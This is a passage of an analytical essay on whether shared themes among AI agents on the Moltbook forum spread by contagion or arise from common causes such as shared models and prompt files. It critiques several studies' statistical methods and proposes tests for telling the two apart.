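If Pilchard's owner invented the fridge-door joke and six hundred other agents repeated it after reading Pilchard's post, Li's tracing would cover only the first step, from the owner to Pilchard.

Even that step can be hard to classify. Scott Alexander, in *Moltbook: After The First Weekend* (2026), reports that the owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism said it happened "while I slept". Alexander suspects that people helped keep the religion going. Both could be true, and the owner's account fits Li's timing data, since an agent can post irregularly while its owner is asleep.

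Owners also influence their agents without telling them what to post. Luo and colleagues compared agents' posts with their owners' tweets and found an average cosine similarity of 0.287, against 0.205 for random pairs. Posts by agents without a public description also resembled their owners' tweets. An owner who often talks about crypto may end up with an agent that does too, although the correlation for crypto was only 0.17.

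*Autoreflection* traces one theme, the isnad, through several of these steps. An isnad is the chain of narrators who passed down a saying of the Prophet Muhammad, and scholars judge the saying by checking each link. On 29 January an agent called AI-Noon compared this to error correction. Its owner's household in Singapore had set it up with prayer reminders and Sufi traditions, so a person had supplied the background, though perhaps not the comparison.

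Another agent, eudaemon_0, adopted AI-Noon's vocabulary within hours and began applying the idea to software security. Alexander suspects the two had also talked through a private messaging app built by eudaemon_0's owner, so the idea may not have spread between them only through the forum. By 8 February, other agents had used the word "isnad" in 4,618 posts and comments. At least one of them, Kindred_Stardust, said it got the idea from a post by eudaemon_0.

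A term from Islamic scholarship is better evidence of contagion than a shared interest in consciousness, because few agents would independently choose it to discuss software. But the count of 4,618 items includes repeated use by the same agents, so it doesn't show how many picked up the word. Of those items, 1,431 mentioned eudaemon_0, only 34 mentioned AI-Noon, and more than two thirds named neither. An agent that popularized the theme can therefore be much easier to find than the one that introduced it.

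Other themes may hardly have spread, despite appearing in many posts. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that urge agents to pass them on, searched about 700,000 Moltbook posts after removing the crypto-token commands. Keywords and a language-model judge narrowed these down to about 2,000 posts by some 400 authors. In every cluster of similar posts, one agent or a handful had written most of the posts, and reposts by others made up a small part. The most prominent example advertised a submolt called m/askmoltys and included a block of text for readers to copy into their own posts, but few did so.

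## Why would agents say the same things without reading each other?

Many agents on Moltbook would probably still write about the same subjects if they could publish posts but not read any. They run on similar models and follow similar instructions, which can be enough to produce matching posts.

### Two hundred posts with no contact

Suppose 50,000 agents wake for a check-in, and each has a 0.4% chance of posting the fridge-door joke. The average number of fridge-door posts in that round is

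50,000 × 0.004 = 200

If 50,000 agents each have a 0.4% chance of writing a version of the same post in a given round, they would write about 200 on average, even though no agent has read another's version. If the agents choose independently, the standard deviation is about 14 (the square root of 50,000 × 0.004 × 0.996), so 95% of rounds would produce between about 170 and 230 of these posts.

The chance doesn't have to be the same for every agent. If 40% of the agents run on a model that makes the joke 1% of the time, and the rest never make it, the average is still 200. An owner who talks to one agent might never notice a habit that appears once in a hundred posts.

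Moltbook had fewer than fifty thousand active agents on every day of its first six weeks. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 33,790 at the peak, on 11 February. If each of those agents had one chance to make the joke, that would give about 135 posts.

If the number of agents and each agent's chance of posting on the theme stayed fixed, the forum would get about 200 fridge-door posts every round. In a cascade, the number of posts per round has to rise, and without contact between agents, that requires more agents or a higher chance that each one posts. The number of agents on Moltbook grew very quickly in its first days, so posts on any theme that each agent had a constant chance of posting about would have grown just as quickly. An outside event can also raise the chance for all agents at once. If a login failure led 2% of the 50,000 agents to post about login keys, the forum would get 1,000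 such posts in one round.

### From shared decisions to shared text

Economists and computer scientists studied this kind of sameness in hiring and lending before agent forums existed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop.

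Kleinberg and Raghavan's main result is that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. The firms then choose in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm used a separate ranking, its top remaining candidate could be better on average. They prove that, for some levels of accuracy, each firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the two firms together would have hired better people if both had kept their human evaluators.

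The loss may be modest in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on this loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widen the definition to include similar systems, such as those that share training data or start from the same model. They measure how often every system fails the same person, compared with how often that would happen if failures were independent:

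homogenization = observed rate at which all systems fail a person / product of the systems' failure rates

If two systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are independent, both should fail the same person 1% of the time. If both actually fail the same person 5% of the time, the ratio of observed to expected overlap is 5. In tests on three datasets, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Sharing a model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it. Outcomes were more alike when developers left the model unchanged and trained only a small final layer than when they adjusted the model itself. OpenClaw owners normally leave the model unchanged and only add text to its prompt. By analogy, a shared base model could make their agents much more alike, although these experiments tested classifiers, not systems that write.

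The hiring result itself doesn't carry over to a forum, because agents that post the same joke aren't competing for one candidate. The loss of independence does carry over. A reader who sees 600 agents make the same observation may take it for 600 separate opinions. If the choices of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then n agents carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 600 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about 10.

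### Four layers of sameness

Agents that have never met on a forum can still have several things in common:

| What agents share | Which agents share it | What it could add to their posts |
|---|---|---|
| A base model | Those whose owners picked the same one | A favourite comparison or turn of phrase |
| Similar training | Nearly all, whatever their model | Stock ideas, such as time as a river |
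| The agent software | Those running OpenClaw | Complaints about lost memory or failed check-ins |
| Prompt files | Those with default or downloaded files | Exact wording, such as "my human" |

Switching to another model removes only the first of these. An owner who replaces Claude with GPT still has an agent that wakes on a timer, keeps its memory in text files and downloads Moltbook's instructions.

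### How alike are answers to the same prompt?

The best-known measurements come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which gives detailed results for 25 models. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. People had made these requests to chatbots, asking for things like a motto or a product description. Models pick each word partly at random, and the team used settings that allow a lot of randomness. Even so, the average cosine similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

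Answers from different models were nearly as close, with pairs of models averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Some of the wording matched too. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models, both made by Alibaba, produced the same nine-word motto. Identical short phrases on a forum therefore don't prove that agents copied each other, even when the agents run on models from different companies.

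Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated part of this work with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The models wrote metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times per topic, and metaphors from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. By this measure, the newer models were about as repetitive as the older ones.

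The dispute is over how to interpret a similarity score of 0.8. Pairs of answers to different requests score about 0.11, and answering the same request accounts for most of the difference. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The 0.11 figure makes 0.8 look extreme, but in the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the comparison as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

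Two models with an average similarity of 0.71 are about as close as two different ideas would be, so the lower end of the range for different models is weak evidence that they share ideas. The upper end is stronger evidence. In one of the tests by Jiang and colleagues, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas.

Labels based on the text give clearer evidence of shared ideas than embeddings do. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each of the 750 metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, so two answers picked at random would both include a river about 65% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so this is close to a worst case. But the fridge-door joke needed only a 0.4% chance to produce 200 posts, about one two-hundredth of the river's share.

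People might also choose the river, since it is an old and common comparison. Neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but didn't use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. For the question of contagion, though, it doesn't matter whether models are less varied than people, since agents that all write about rivers because people have always done so still have a common cause.

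A small check in the same paper is the most useful comparison for a forum. Two answers to different requests had a similarity of 0.111 if one model wrote both and 0.109 if different models did. This suggests that a shared model leads agents to the same subjects mainly when their prompts are similar. The similarity scores come from embeddings, which mostly capture subject matter, so they could miss a favourite phrase.

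### Shared mistakes

Multiple-choice questions can also test whether different models make the same choices. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong.

| | 71 models | 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42.3% |
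| Expected if models guessed at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Among the 71 models, those from the same company agreed more often, but accuracy mattered more. In the team's regression, sharing a company raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points. Agreement was 13.5 points higher between two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average than between two models of average accuracy. Owners who all choose accurate models may therefore get less variety than the number of companies suggests.

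Random guessing is a weak baseline here too, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and people would fall for it as well. If the answer key is wrong on some questions, accurate models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong, which could explain part of the link with accuracy.

One pair of models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, stood out by giving the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two. Whatever the reason, counting model names can overstate how many different models a group of agents uses.

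### What an OpenClaw agent reads before it posts

Agents on a forum don't all receive one short request, as the models in these experiments did. But their prompts overlap a lot. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, examined the prompt that OpenClaw assembled for one Moltbook agent, called Corvus, and estimated the size of each part:

| Part of the prompt | Tokens |
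|---|---|
| System prompt | 9,600 |
| Descriptions of tools | 8,000 |
| Moltbook interaction state | 3,750 |
| Configuration files, including SOUL.md and MEMORY.md | 3,430 |
| Moltbook's instructions | 500 |

These add up to about 25,300 tokens, and the session history adds at least 2,000 more. The system prompt and tool descriptions make up about 70% of the 25,300, and they should be much the same for every agent with the same version of OpenClaw and the same tools. A 200-token forum post would be less than 1% of the total.

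Dube and colleagues conclude that this fixed text largely determines what agents write, but the token counts can't establish that. A check-in can fetch 25 posts, which would add 5,000 tokens if they arrived in full, or about a sixth of the prompt. The team reports that each request's result is limited to 4,000 characters, which would reduce this to roughly 1,000 tokens. More importantly, a text's length doesn't reliably indicate its influence. The 8,000 tokens about tools rarely become the subject of a post, and a one-line request at the end of a long prompt can determine the whole answer.

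The content of the files is better evidence. SOUL.md includes the lines "You're becoming someone" and "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory". An agent that reads this before every post has a reason to write about memory and identity even if no other agent brings them up. Many did write about them, including one that complained that its memory "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember".

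To measure how common such posts were, Dube and colleagues sorted posts from Moltbook's first three weeks into 733 topics. Those about the agents themselves made up 10.4% of the topics but 21.3% of the posts, and the team attributes this doubling to the identity files. However, the doubling shows only that these topics were about twice as large as the average topic, which could be because agents tend to write about themselves or because the software split subjects such as finance into many small topics. The doubling therefore adds little to the 21.3% share, which is informative by itself.

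Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, also found agent identity and consciousness among six main themes in posts collected about five days after launch. That early date fits a common cause, but contagion is still possible, because even at the original four-hour interval an agent could have checked the forum 30 times by then.

The prompt files can't explain every similarity. Dube and colleagues quote an agent that made the isnad comparison when writing about software skills. They found no source for it in the identity files and attribute it to the model's training. The agent could also have picked it up from posts by eudaemon_0 or others on Moltbook. Inspecting one agent's files can't show which explanation is right.

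Dube and colleagues suggest an experiment, which they haven't run, that could test the influence of SOUL.md directly. It would involve shortening the file, or changing its content from session to session, and checking whether agents then write less about themselves.

### Signs of a common cause on Moltbook

Agents' profiles may be better evidence of a common cause than their posts, because an agent that writes its description when it registers has probably read little or nothing on the forum. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 62.0% of agents described themselves as related to AI or technology, and 18.3% as helpers or assistants.

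The agents' profile descriptions don't seem to come from their owners. Owners' Twitter profiles used words such as "founder" and "crypto", while agents wrote "AI assistant" and "here to help". On average, an agent's profile and its owner's shared only 1.9% of their distinct words. But short texts rarely share many words, and Luo and colleagues found that agents' posts resembled their owners' tweets slightly more than chance would predict.

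The 62.0% is also less striking than it seems, because these accounts belong to AI programs and a program that calls itself an AI assistant is describing itself accurately. The assistant-like tone is more informative, because companies train their models to be helpful assistants and OpenClaw is presented as a personal assistant.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also sorted posts into 13 subjects. AI and technology was the most common subject in 79.7% of the 863 communities they analysed, including ones with names such as "philosophy" and "security". In the median community, however, the most common subject accounted for only 23% of posts, so more than three quarters were about something else.

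The team's cut-off doesn't support its stronger claim that 92.5% of these communities contain every subject in similar proportions. The cut-off is an entropy of 2.0, which corresponds to only four equally common subjects out of 13 if the team used base-2 logarithms, or about seven if it used natural logarithms.

In any case, an interest in AI is much broader than a theme.

### Moltbook compared with Reddit

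If shared models and prompts make agents write alike, Moltbook's communities should be harder to tell apart than Reddit's. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Simulacra in the Wild* with five communities that exist on both sites: consciousness, philosophy, offmychest, technology and trading. They collected 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit, all from Moltbook's first two weeks, and trained a classifier to predict which community a text came from.

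| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, all authors | 60.3% | 74.1% |
| Correct guesses, authors in one community only | 80.2% | 73.5% |
| Authors active in two or more of the five | 33.8% | 0.5% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Moltbook's communities look more alike at first, but the difference reverses once the team removes agents that post in several communities. Much of the apparent sameness therefore seems to come from the same agents writing in different places. The analysis is correlational, and agents that stick to one community may differ in other ways. For example, some may be single-purpose bots, whose texts are easy to classify.

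The result is evidence against the idea that shared models erase the differences between subjects, but it is little help in judging whether agents discussing one subject produce the same themes. If every agent in the consciousness community made the same joke, the classifier would recognise that community more easily.

Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, compared Moltbook's first six months with Reddit in 2008, soon after Reddit let users create communities. They represented each community by the average embedding of up to 200 post titles. Communities were slightly more similar in content on Moltbook, where the average distance between them was 0.615, than on Reddit, where it was 0.662. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

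Agents that post in many places may not explain this gap. By Di Ciocco and colleagues' measure, agents concentrated their comments in fewer communities than Reddit users did. The 33.8% in the table doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Goyal and colleagues count any agent that posted even once in a second community, while Di Ciocco and colleagues measure how evenly an agent spreads its comments. The 0.5% is also less remarkable than it looks, because Reddit today has so many communities that very few people would be active in two of any five.

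Goyal and colleagues also compared the use of key terms on the two sites. In the consciousness communities, agents used them much as people do, with a distance of 0.077 between the average embeddings. In offmychest, where people share personal troubles, the distance was 0.345. The team suggests that models learned the language of consciousness from the large amount of philosophy in their training data. If so, agents already had this language before Moltbook opened.

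### Why agents still differ

Individual agents can be very easy to recognise by their writing. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell 50 authors apart, and it was right 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit. With only ten texts per author, its accuracy was 80.0% on Moltbook and 30.4% on Reddit. But the 50 were among the most active accounts, and an account that repeats one advertisement is easy to identify. When the team plotted the style of all authors with at least five texts, most agents formed a tight cluster and a minority lay far outside it. Ordinary agents may therefore be much more alike than the classifier's accuracy suggests.

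Posts on Moltbook also don't seem very similar on average. Dube and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.230 between posts and the comments directly below them, and two unrelated posts would presumably score lower. But a theme can be common without noticeably raising the average. If 200 of 50,000 posts contain the fridge-door joke, only about one in 62,500 pairs of posts has it in both. Even if those pairs scored 0.9 instead of 0.1, the overall average would rise by about 0.00001.

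Different personas should reduce the overlap, though the evidence is indirect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor. One told the model it was a poet known for startling images and avoiding clichés. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the team could classify. A similar fall would cut the 200 fridge-door posts to about 145. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

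That experiment gave every model the same persona, so it doesn't show what happens when thousands of owners each write their own. Varied personas might make agents' ideas much more diverse. But owners who keep the default SOUL.md give their agents the same persona, which could lead those agents to a different set of shared ideas.

Randomness in how a model picks words adds less variety than one might expect. The result that 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8 came from a test in which Jiang and colleagues doubled the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, and used a sampling method designed to increase variety. Randomness also averages out in a large group. It makes any one agent hard to predict, but with 50,000 agents it mostly changes which of them make the joke, while the total stays close to 200.

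## How can contagion be told apart from a common cause?

Sprat caught the fridge-door joke from Pilchard if Sprat would have been less likely to write it without Pilchard's post. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, defines contagion similarly, as the difference between what a person does after a contact behaves one way and what that person would have done if the contact had behaved differently. A forum archive contains only what happened, so researchers have to estimate what Sprat would have written without Pilchard's post. They do this by comparing Sprat with other agents, which may differ from Sprat in ways that affect what they post.

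### The problem as a diagram

In a diagram, an arrow from Pilchard's post to Sprat's later post represents contagion, which means that reading Pilchard's post helped cause Sprat's.

Each post has a box above it for the traits of the agent that wrote it, such as its base model, personality file and owner's interests, and an arrow runs from the box down to the post. A third box, between these two, shows whether Sprat reads Pilchard. If agents mostly come across agents like themselves, which sociologists call homophily, arrows run from both trait boxes to the middle one. An outside event, such as a login failure, can also have arrows to both posts.

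Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate these routes with the old question of whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him. They might also be friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they met in a club for thrill-seekers. Or they might both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940. Stopping Joey would make Ian less likely to jump only if Joey's example was part of Ian's reason for jumping.

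### Manski's reflection problem

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asked whether data on a population's behaviour can show that a group's average behaviour influences its members. He called the difficulty of answering this the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) explained that someone who sees a person and their reflection move together can't tell from the movements alone whether one causes the other or something else moves both.

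A simplified version of his model shows why. Let a be the share of a submolt's agents that make the fridge-door joke, c the share that would make it if no agent influenced another, and β the strength of the average's pull on each member:

a = c + βa, so a = c / (1 − β)

If 10% of the agents make the joke, the data would look the same whether c is 10% with no influence (β = 0), 5% with β = 0.5, or 2% with β = 0.8.

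Manski's working paper of the same title (1991) examines when comparing several groups can help. It doesn't help if all members of a group have the same relevant traits, because the group's average then changes only when the traits do. It also doesn't help if every group has the same mix of traits, because the averages are then all equal. Between these extremes, comparing groups can work. If Claude agents joke more in submolts with many joke-prone agents than in submolts with few, and the submolts are otherwise alike, the group is probably influencing the Claude agents.

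To tell contagion apart from a common cause, a researcher has to know whose behaviour each agent responds to, and Manski showed that researchers can't infer this from data on behaviour. On Moltbook, an agent responds to the posts it fetched, but the public archives don't record which posts those were.

### Why more detailed data don't solve it

A record of which agent posted what, and when, contains more information than a group average. Shalizi and Thomas proved that it still isn't enough to tell contagion from a common cause if hidden traits affect both what agents post and whom they are in contact with.

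Even if the diagram has no arrow between the two posts, Pilchard's joke is a clue to Pilchard's model. Because the two agents are in contact, it is also a clue to Sprat's model, and therefore to what Sprat will write. Adding both agents' earlier posts to the analysis doesn't remove this link, because those posts only partly reveal the hidden traits.

According to Shalizi and Thomas, a researcher can tell contagion apart from a common cause by measuring either all the traits that affect what agents post or all the traits that affect who is in contact with whom.

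They also show that a popular test for contagion fails. If Sprat follows Pilchard but Pilchard doesn't follow Sprat, influence should run only from Pilchard to Sprat, so a stronger statistical link in that direction might seem to prove contagion. But in 5,000 simulations of networks of 400 people with hidden traits and no influence, the link was stronger in that direction about 77% of the time, when a valid test would have given about 50%.

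Contagion can also look like a shared trait. In another simulation, people started with random choices and then copied their neighbours, who were mostly of the same type as themselves. Type soon predicted choice, even though people's type had no effect on what they chose. On a forum, a joke that happens to start among Claude agents and spreads mainly between them could easily be mistaken for a quirk of Claude.

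### An example with two model families

Suppose half of a forum's agents run on models from family A, which make the fridge-door joke 10% of the time, and half on models from family B, which make it 1% of the time. For 90% of an agent's contacts, the model is from the agent's own family. Agents never influence each other. In 200,000 pairs of an agent and a contact, the average result would be:

| | Contact made the joke | Contact didn't |
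|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 11,000 | 189,000 |
| Agents in family A | 9,100 | 90,900 |
| Agents in family B | 1,900 | 98,100 |
| Family A agents that joke (10%) | 910 | 9,090 |
| Family B agents that joke (1%) | 19 | 981 |
| All agents that joke | 929, or 8.4% | 10,071, or 5.3% |

An agent is almost 60% more likely to make the joke if its contact did. The contact's joke has no effect, but it indicates that the agent is probably in family A.

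The gap depends on how similar contacts are. If only 70% of contacts shared a family, the two rates would be 7.0% and 5.4%. If contacts were random, both would be 5.5%. A site-wide feed that shows every agent the same posts should therefore cause less of this problem than submolts and follows, which let similar agents find each other. Agents also sort themselves by choosing which posts to comment on.

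### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | What it assumes | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Nothing else makes agents post soon after one another | Anyone with the public data |
| Shuffled baseline | Only contagion makes the real data differ from shuffled data | Anyone with the public data |
| Matched comparison | The researcher has measured the traits that matter | Outsiders roughly; much better with data from owners or the platform |
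| Outage or rule change | The event changed what agents read, and nothing else relevant | Outsiders, if the event is public and spared some agents |
| Randomised exposure | Chance decides who sees a theme, and it doesn't leak between groups | The platform, or owners for their own agents |

**Timing** can rule contagion out, since an agent that made the joke before Pilchard can't have caught it from Pilchard. It is much weaker evidence that contagion happened. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, searched Moltbook's first three weeks for phrases of two to five words that at least two agents had used. They found 10,323 and treated each as a cascade that began with the earliest post. By this definition, "my human" spread from whichever agent wrote it first, even though it closely follows the instruction files. Yee and Koh consider five-word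 matches unlikely to arise independently, but Jiang and colleagues found two Qwen models writing the same nine-word motto.

Yee and Koh also estimated how exposure to a phrase affects an agent's chance of using it. In their regression, the chance rises from about 0.8% with no exposures to 22% after 22 exposures. But the exposure counts are only guesses, and the archive doesn't record which model each agent uses, as the team acknowledges. Their second statistical model instead links each further exposure to a 47% lower rate of adoption. They describe both results as saturation, but saturation should only weaken the effect of extra exposures, not reverse it.

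**Shuffled baselines** show how much clustering chance would produce. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, tracked mentions of 47 technical capabilities across Moltbook communities. They shuffled the times of the mentions 1,000 times without changing which agent had posted in which community. For harmless capabilities, such as Python, the real timing differed from the shuffled timing more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). The result was clearer for capabilities with both good and bad uses, such as automated trading (p < 0.001). Risky capabilities, such as exploits, showed no sign of spread (p = 0.993).

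A shuffle breaks up every pattern in time, whether or not contagion caused it. *Behind the Prompt* acknowledges that agents with similar prompts could have produced the mentions independently. Individual agents posting in bursts could also explain the pattern. In *Let There Be Claws*, the median account's first and last observed actions were 2.48 minutes apart. If such an account mentions trading five times in two minutes, a shuffle scatters those mentions over 12 days, so the real data look clustered by comparison.

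In the two-family example, a shuffle would correctly find no sign of contagion as long as the rates stayed at 10% and 1%. But if the company behind family A updated its models on Tuesday, and the new versions made the joke much more often, family A agents would start joking at about the same time. Since they are mostly each other's contacts, this would look like contagion.

### Matched comparisons

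In the two-family example, matching solves the problem completely. Whether or not their contact made the joke, family A agents make it 10% of the time and family B agents make it 1% of the time. A researcher who compares agents only within a family correctly finds no effect.

The best-known study of this kind is about people. *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) followed 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger for about five months after the launch of a mobile app, Yahoo! Go. Friends were 100% to 500% more likely to adopt the app within two days of each other than they would have been if adoption times were shuffled.

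The team then used 46 characteristics, including age, location, phone use and the kinds of pages people read, to estimate each user's chance of having a friend with the app. They matched users who had such a friend with similar users who didn't.

In the first two weeks, users with at least one friend on the app adopted it about nine times as often as randomly chosen users, but only about three times as often as matched users. Overall, methods that ignored similarity overestimated influence by 300% to 700%. Influence could explain at most 49.8% of adoptions among people who had a friend with the app. This is an upper limit because unmeasured similarities, such as friends seeing the same advertisement, would count as influence.

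A later study, *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (2017), checked such estimates against a randomised experiment at Facebook. Simple comparisons overstated the effect of friends on sharing by 320%. Adjusting for demographics helped little, but adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91% of the bias, leaving an overestimate of about 29%. Adjusting for more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97% of the bias.

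The Facebook result suggests matching agents on what they wrote before a theme appeared. That would work only for the minority of agents with long posting histories. An agent's owner can also change its model overnight, which makes its earlier posts a poor guide to what it will write next.

Researchers who don't know an agent's base model could guess it from the agent's writing, but the guesses have to be accurate. If a researcher in the two-family example guesses the family correctly 80% of the time, with random mistakes, matching agents on these guesses reduces the false effect only from 3.1 percentage points to 2.0. Owners could remove the guessing error by saying which models their agents use.

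Moltbook could also use Shalizi and Thomas's other solution. Its own code builds the feeds, so it could record exactly which posts it served to each agent and why.

### Outages, rule changes and chance

A sudden event can serve as an experiment if it changes what some agents read but doesn't affect others. Moltbook's best-known interruptions don't meet this condition. The security outage disrupted posting as well as reading, which undermines Li's comparison of themes before and after it. Changes to the instruction files applied to every agent at once.

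The feed may provide better evidence. At the posting rate of 31 January, the ten newest posts covered about 20 seconds. If Pilchard posts at 9:00:00, an agent that fetches the list at 9:00:10 will probably see the joke, and one that fetches it at 9:00:40 probably won't. That half-minute difference should have almost nothing to do with an agent's model or interests. Moltbook could use its fetch logs to compare what thousands of such agents wrote next. Outsiders don't have these logs, but they can tell roughly when an agent was online from its other activity.

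Deliberate randomisation is stronger because the researcher controls who sees the post. Moltbook could hide a new joke from half of its agents, chosen at random, so that the two halves would be alike, on average, in every trait, measured or not. The joke could still reach agents in the half it was hidden from through posts by agents that had seen the original, which would make the measured effect too small. Randomising whole submolts instead of individual agents would reduce this leakage, though not for agents that read the site-wide feed.

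Outside researchers can randomise what they post, but not who reads it. For example, they could take a list of submolts, post an invented word in a randomly chosen half of them, and see where other agents start using it. No model is likely to come up with that word on its own. However, it is difficult to get agents to react. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes an experiment with 45 posts asking agents to recommend users or posts, of which 30 got no comments.

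### Does hostility spread through comment threads?

*MoltNet* reports that 13.7% of comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts, and treats this difference as a sign that conflict is contagious. A language model identified the conflict, and the paper doesn't report any adjustment for a thread's subject.

The thread's subject could explain the whole difference. Suppose 100 of 2,000 threads are about heated subjects. In these threads, 30% of posts and 20% of comments are hostile, compared with 1% and 3% in the other 1,900. Every thread gets 100 comments, and commenters ignore the post's tone. Then 13.4% of comments under hostile posts are hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. I chose the inputs to reproduce the published figures, so this example doesn't show that the subject is the real explanation.

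The figures for replies to comments (25.9% hostile after a hostile early comment, 11.1% otherwise) have the same problem. Even the lower rate is three times that for comments under ordinary posts, so threads that develop replies seem to be unusually argumentative already. Two agents that keep insulting each other would also raise the higher figure, even if their hostility didn't spread to any other agent.

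Some direct effect is still very likely, since insults tend to provoke responses, and researchers could use the public data to estimate its size better. They could compare hostile and civil posts on the same subject in the same submolt, or comments made shortly before and after a hostile comment in the same thread. Neither comparison would show that agents carry hostility into their later posts elsewhere, which they would have to do for it to spread across the forum.

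### Does negative sentiment spread?

Ben Chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*. They used 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from Moltbook, dated 27 January to 6 May. A language model trained on tweets classed each text as negative, neutral or positive. It agreed with human labels on 84% of 300 test items, compared with 62% for the next best of the four models they tried.

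They then linked each comment to the post or comment it answered:

| Text being answered | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| All comments | 19.6% | 53.8% | 26.6% |

Neutral replies are no more common after negative texts (53.4%) than overall (53.8%), so the majority of neutral replies to negative texts is weak support for Ben Chaabane and colleagues' conclusion that agents neutralise negativity more than they spread it. One of their tests was whether fewer than half of the replies to negative texts are negative, which is very easy to pass when only a fifth of all comments are negative.

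Their shuffled baselines are more informative. In the original data, 29.7% of replies to negative texts were negative. That share fell to 19.6% when they randomly reassigned the replies' labels, and to 19.7% when they shuffled which text each reply answered. Negative texts therefore get about one and a half times as many negative replies as chance would produce. By the same measure, the association is even stronger for positive sentiment. Contagion would cause this association, which the paper's emphasis on neutral replies obscures.

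The shuffles don't show that contagion caused it, because they also break the link between a reply and the subject of the text it answers. A post about a crashed server and a helpful reply about the same crash may both count as negative because of their wording.

Some agents may also write negatively no matter what they are answering, and mostly answer negative posts. Ben Chaabane and colleagues leave comparing each agent with itself to future work, but one of their checks suggests this comparison would matter. Without the most active 10% of agents, the share of negative replies to negative texts falls to 23.5%. If the chance level stays near 19.6%, the most active agents account for more than half of the excess over chance, but the paper doesn't give a new baseline for the remaining agents.

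The statistical tests also make the results look more certain than they are. They treat the parent-reply pairs as independent, but only 20,309 agents wrote the 1.5 million comments, about 73 each on average.

Negative posts received an average of 1.54 comments, compared with 0.43 for neutral posts and 0.38 for positive ones. Token commands, which rarely get comments and probably count as neutral, could help explain the low neutral figure but not the positive one. The averages are rough because the archive is missing most comments. Even if negative posts do get more comments, that would show that negativity gets attention, not that it spreads.

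The team looked for slower spread by comparing daily averages. Post sentiment had a correlation of 0.550 with comment sentiment on the same day and 0.540 with comment sentiment the next day. They take this as a sign that negativity doesn't build up over time. But agents could check the forum every half hour, so a mood could spread and fade within a day, and the same-day correlation would include that spread. An outside event that lasted two days would raise both correlations without any contagion.

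The paper compares Moltbook with earlier findings about people, which came from other platforms and used other measures. Despite its title, it contains no data from a human network, so its suggestion that agents may be less emotionally contagious than people is untested. A fair comparison would apply the same classifier and shuffles to Reddit threads.

### Rerunning an agent with a post removed

Shalizi and Thomas point out that researchers usually can't make one person do something to see whether a friend copies it, let alone repeat the trial. With AI agents, researchers can come close to doing both. Anything that influences an agent's text has to act through its model, the model's settings or the prompt, so if the owner logs all three, no hidden trait is left to confound the result.

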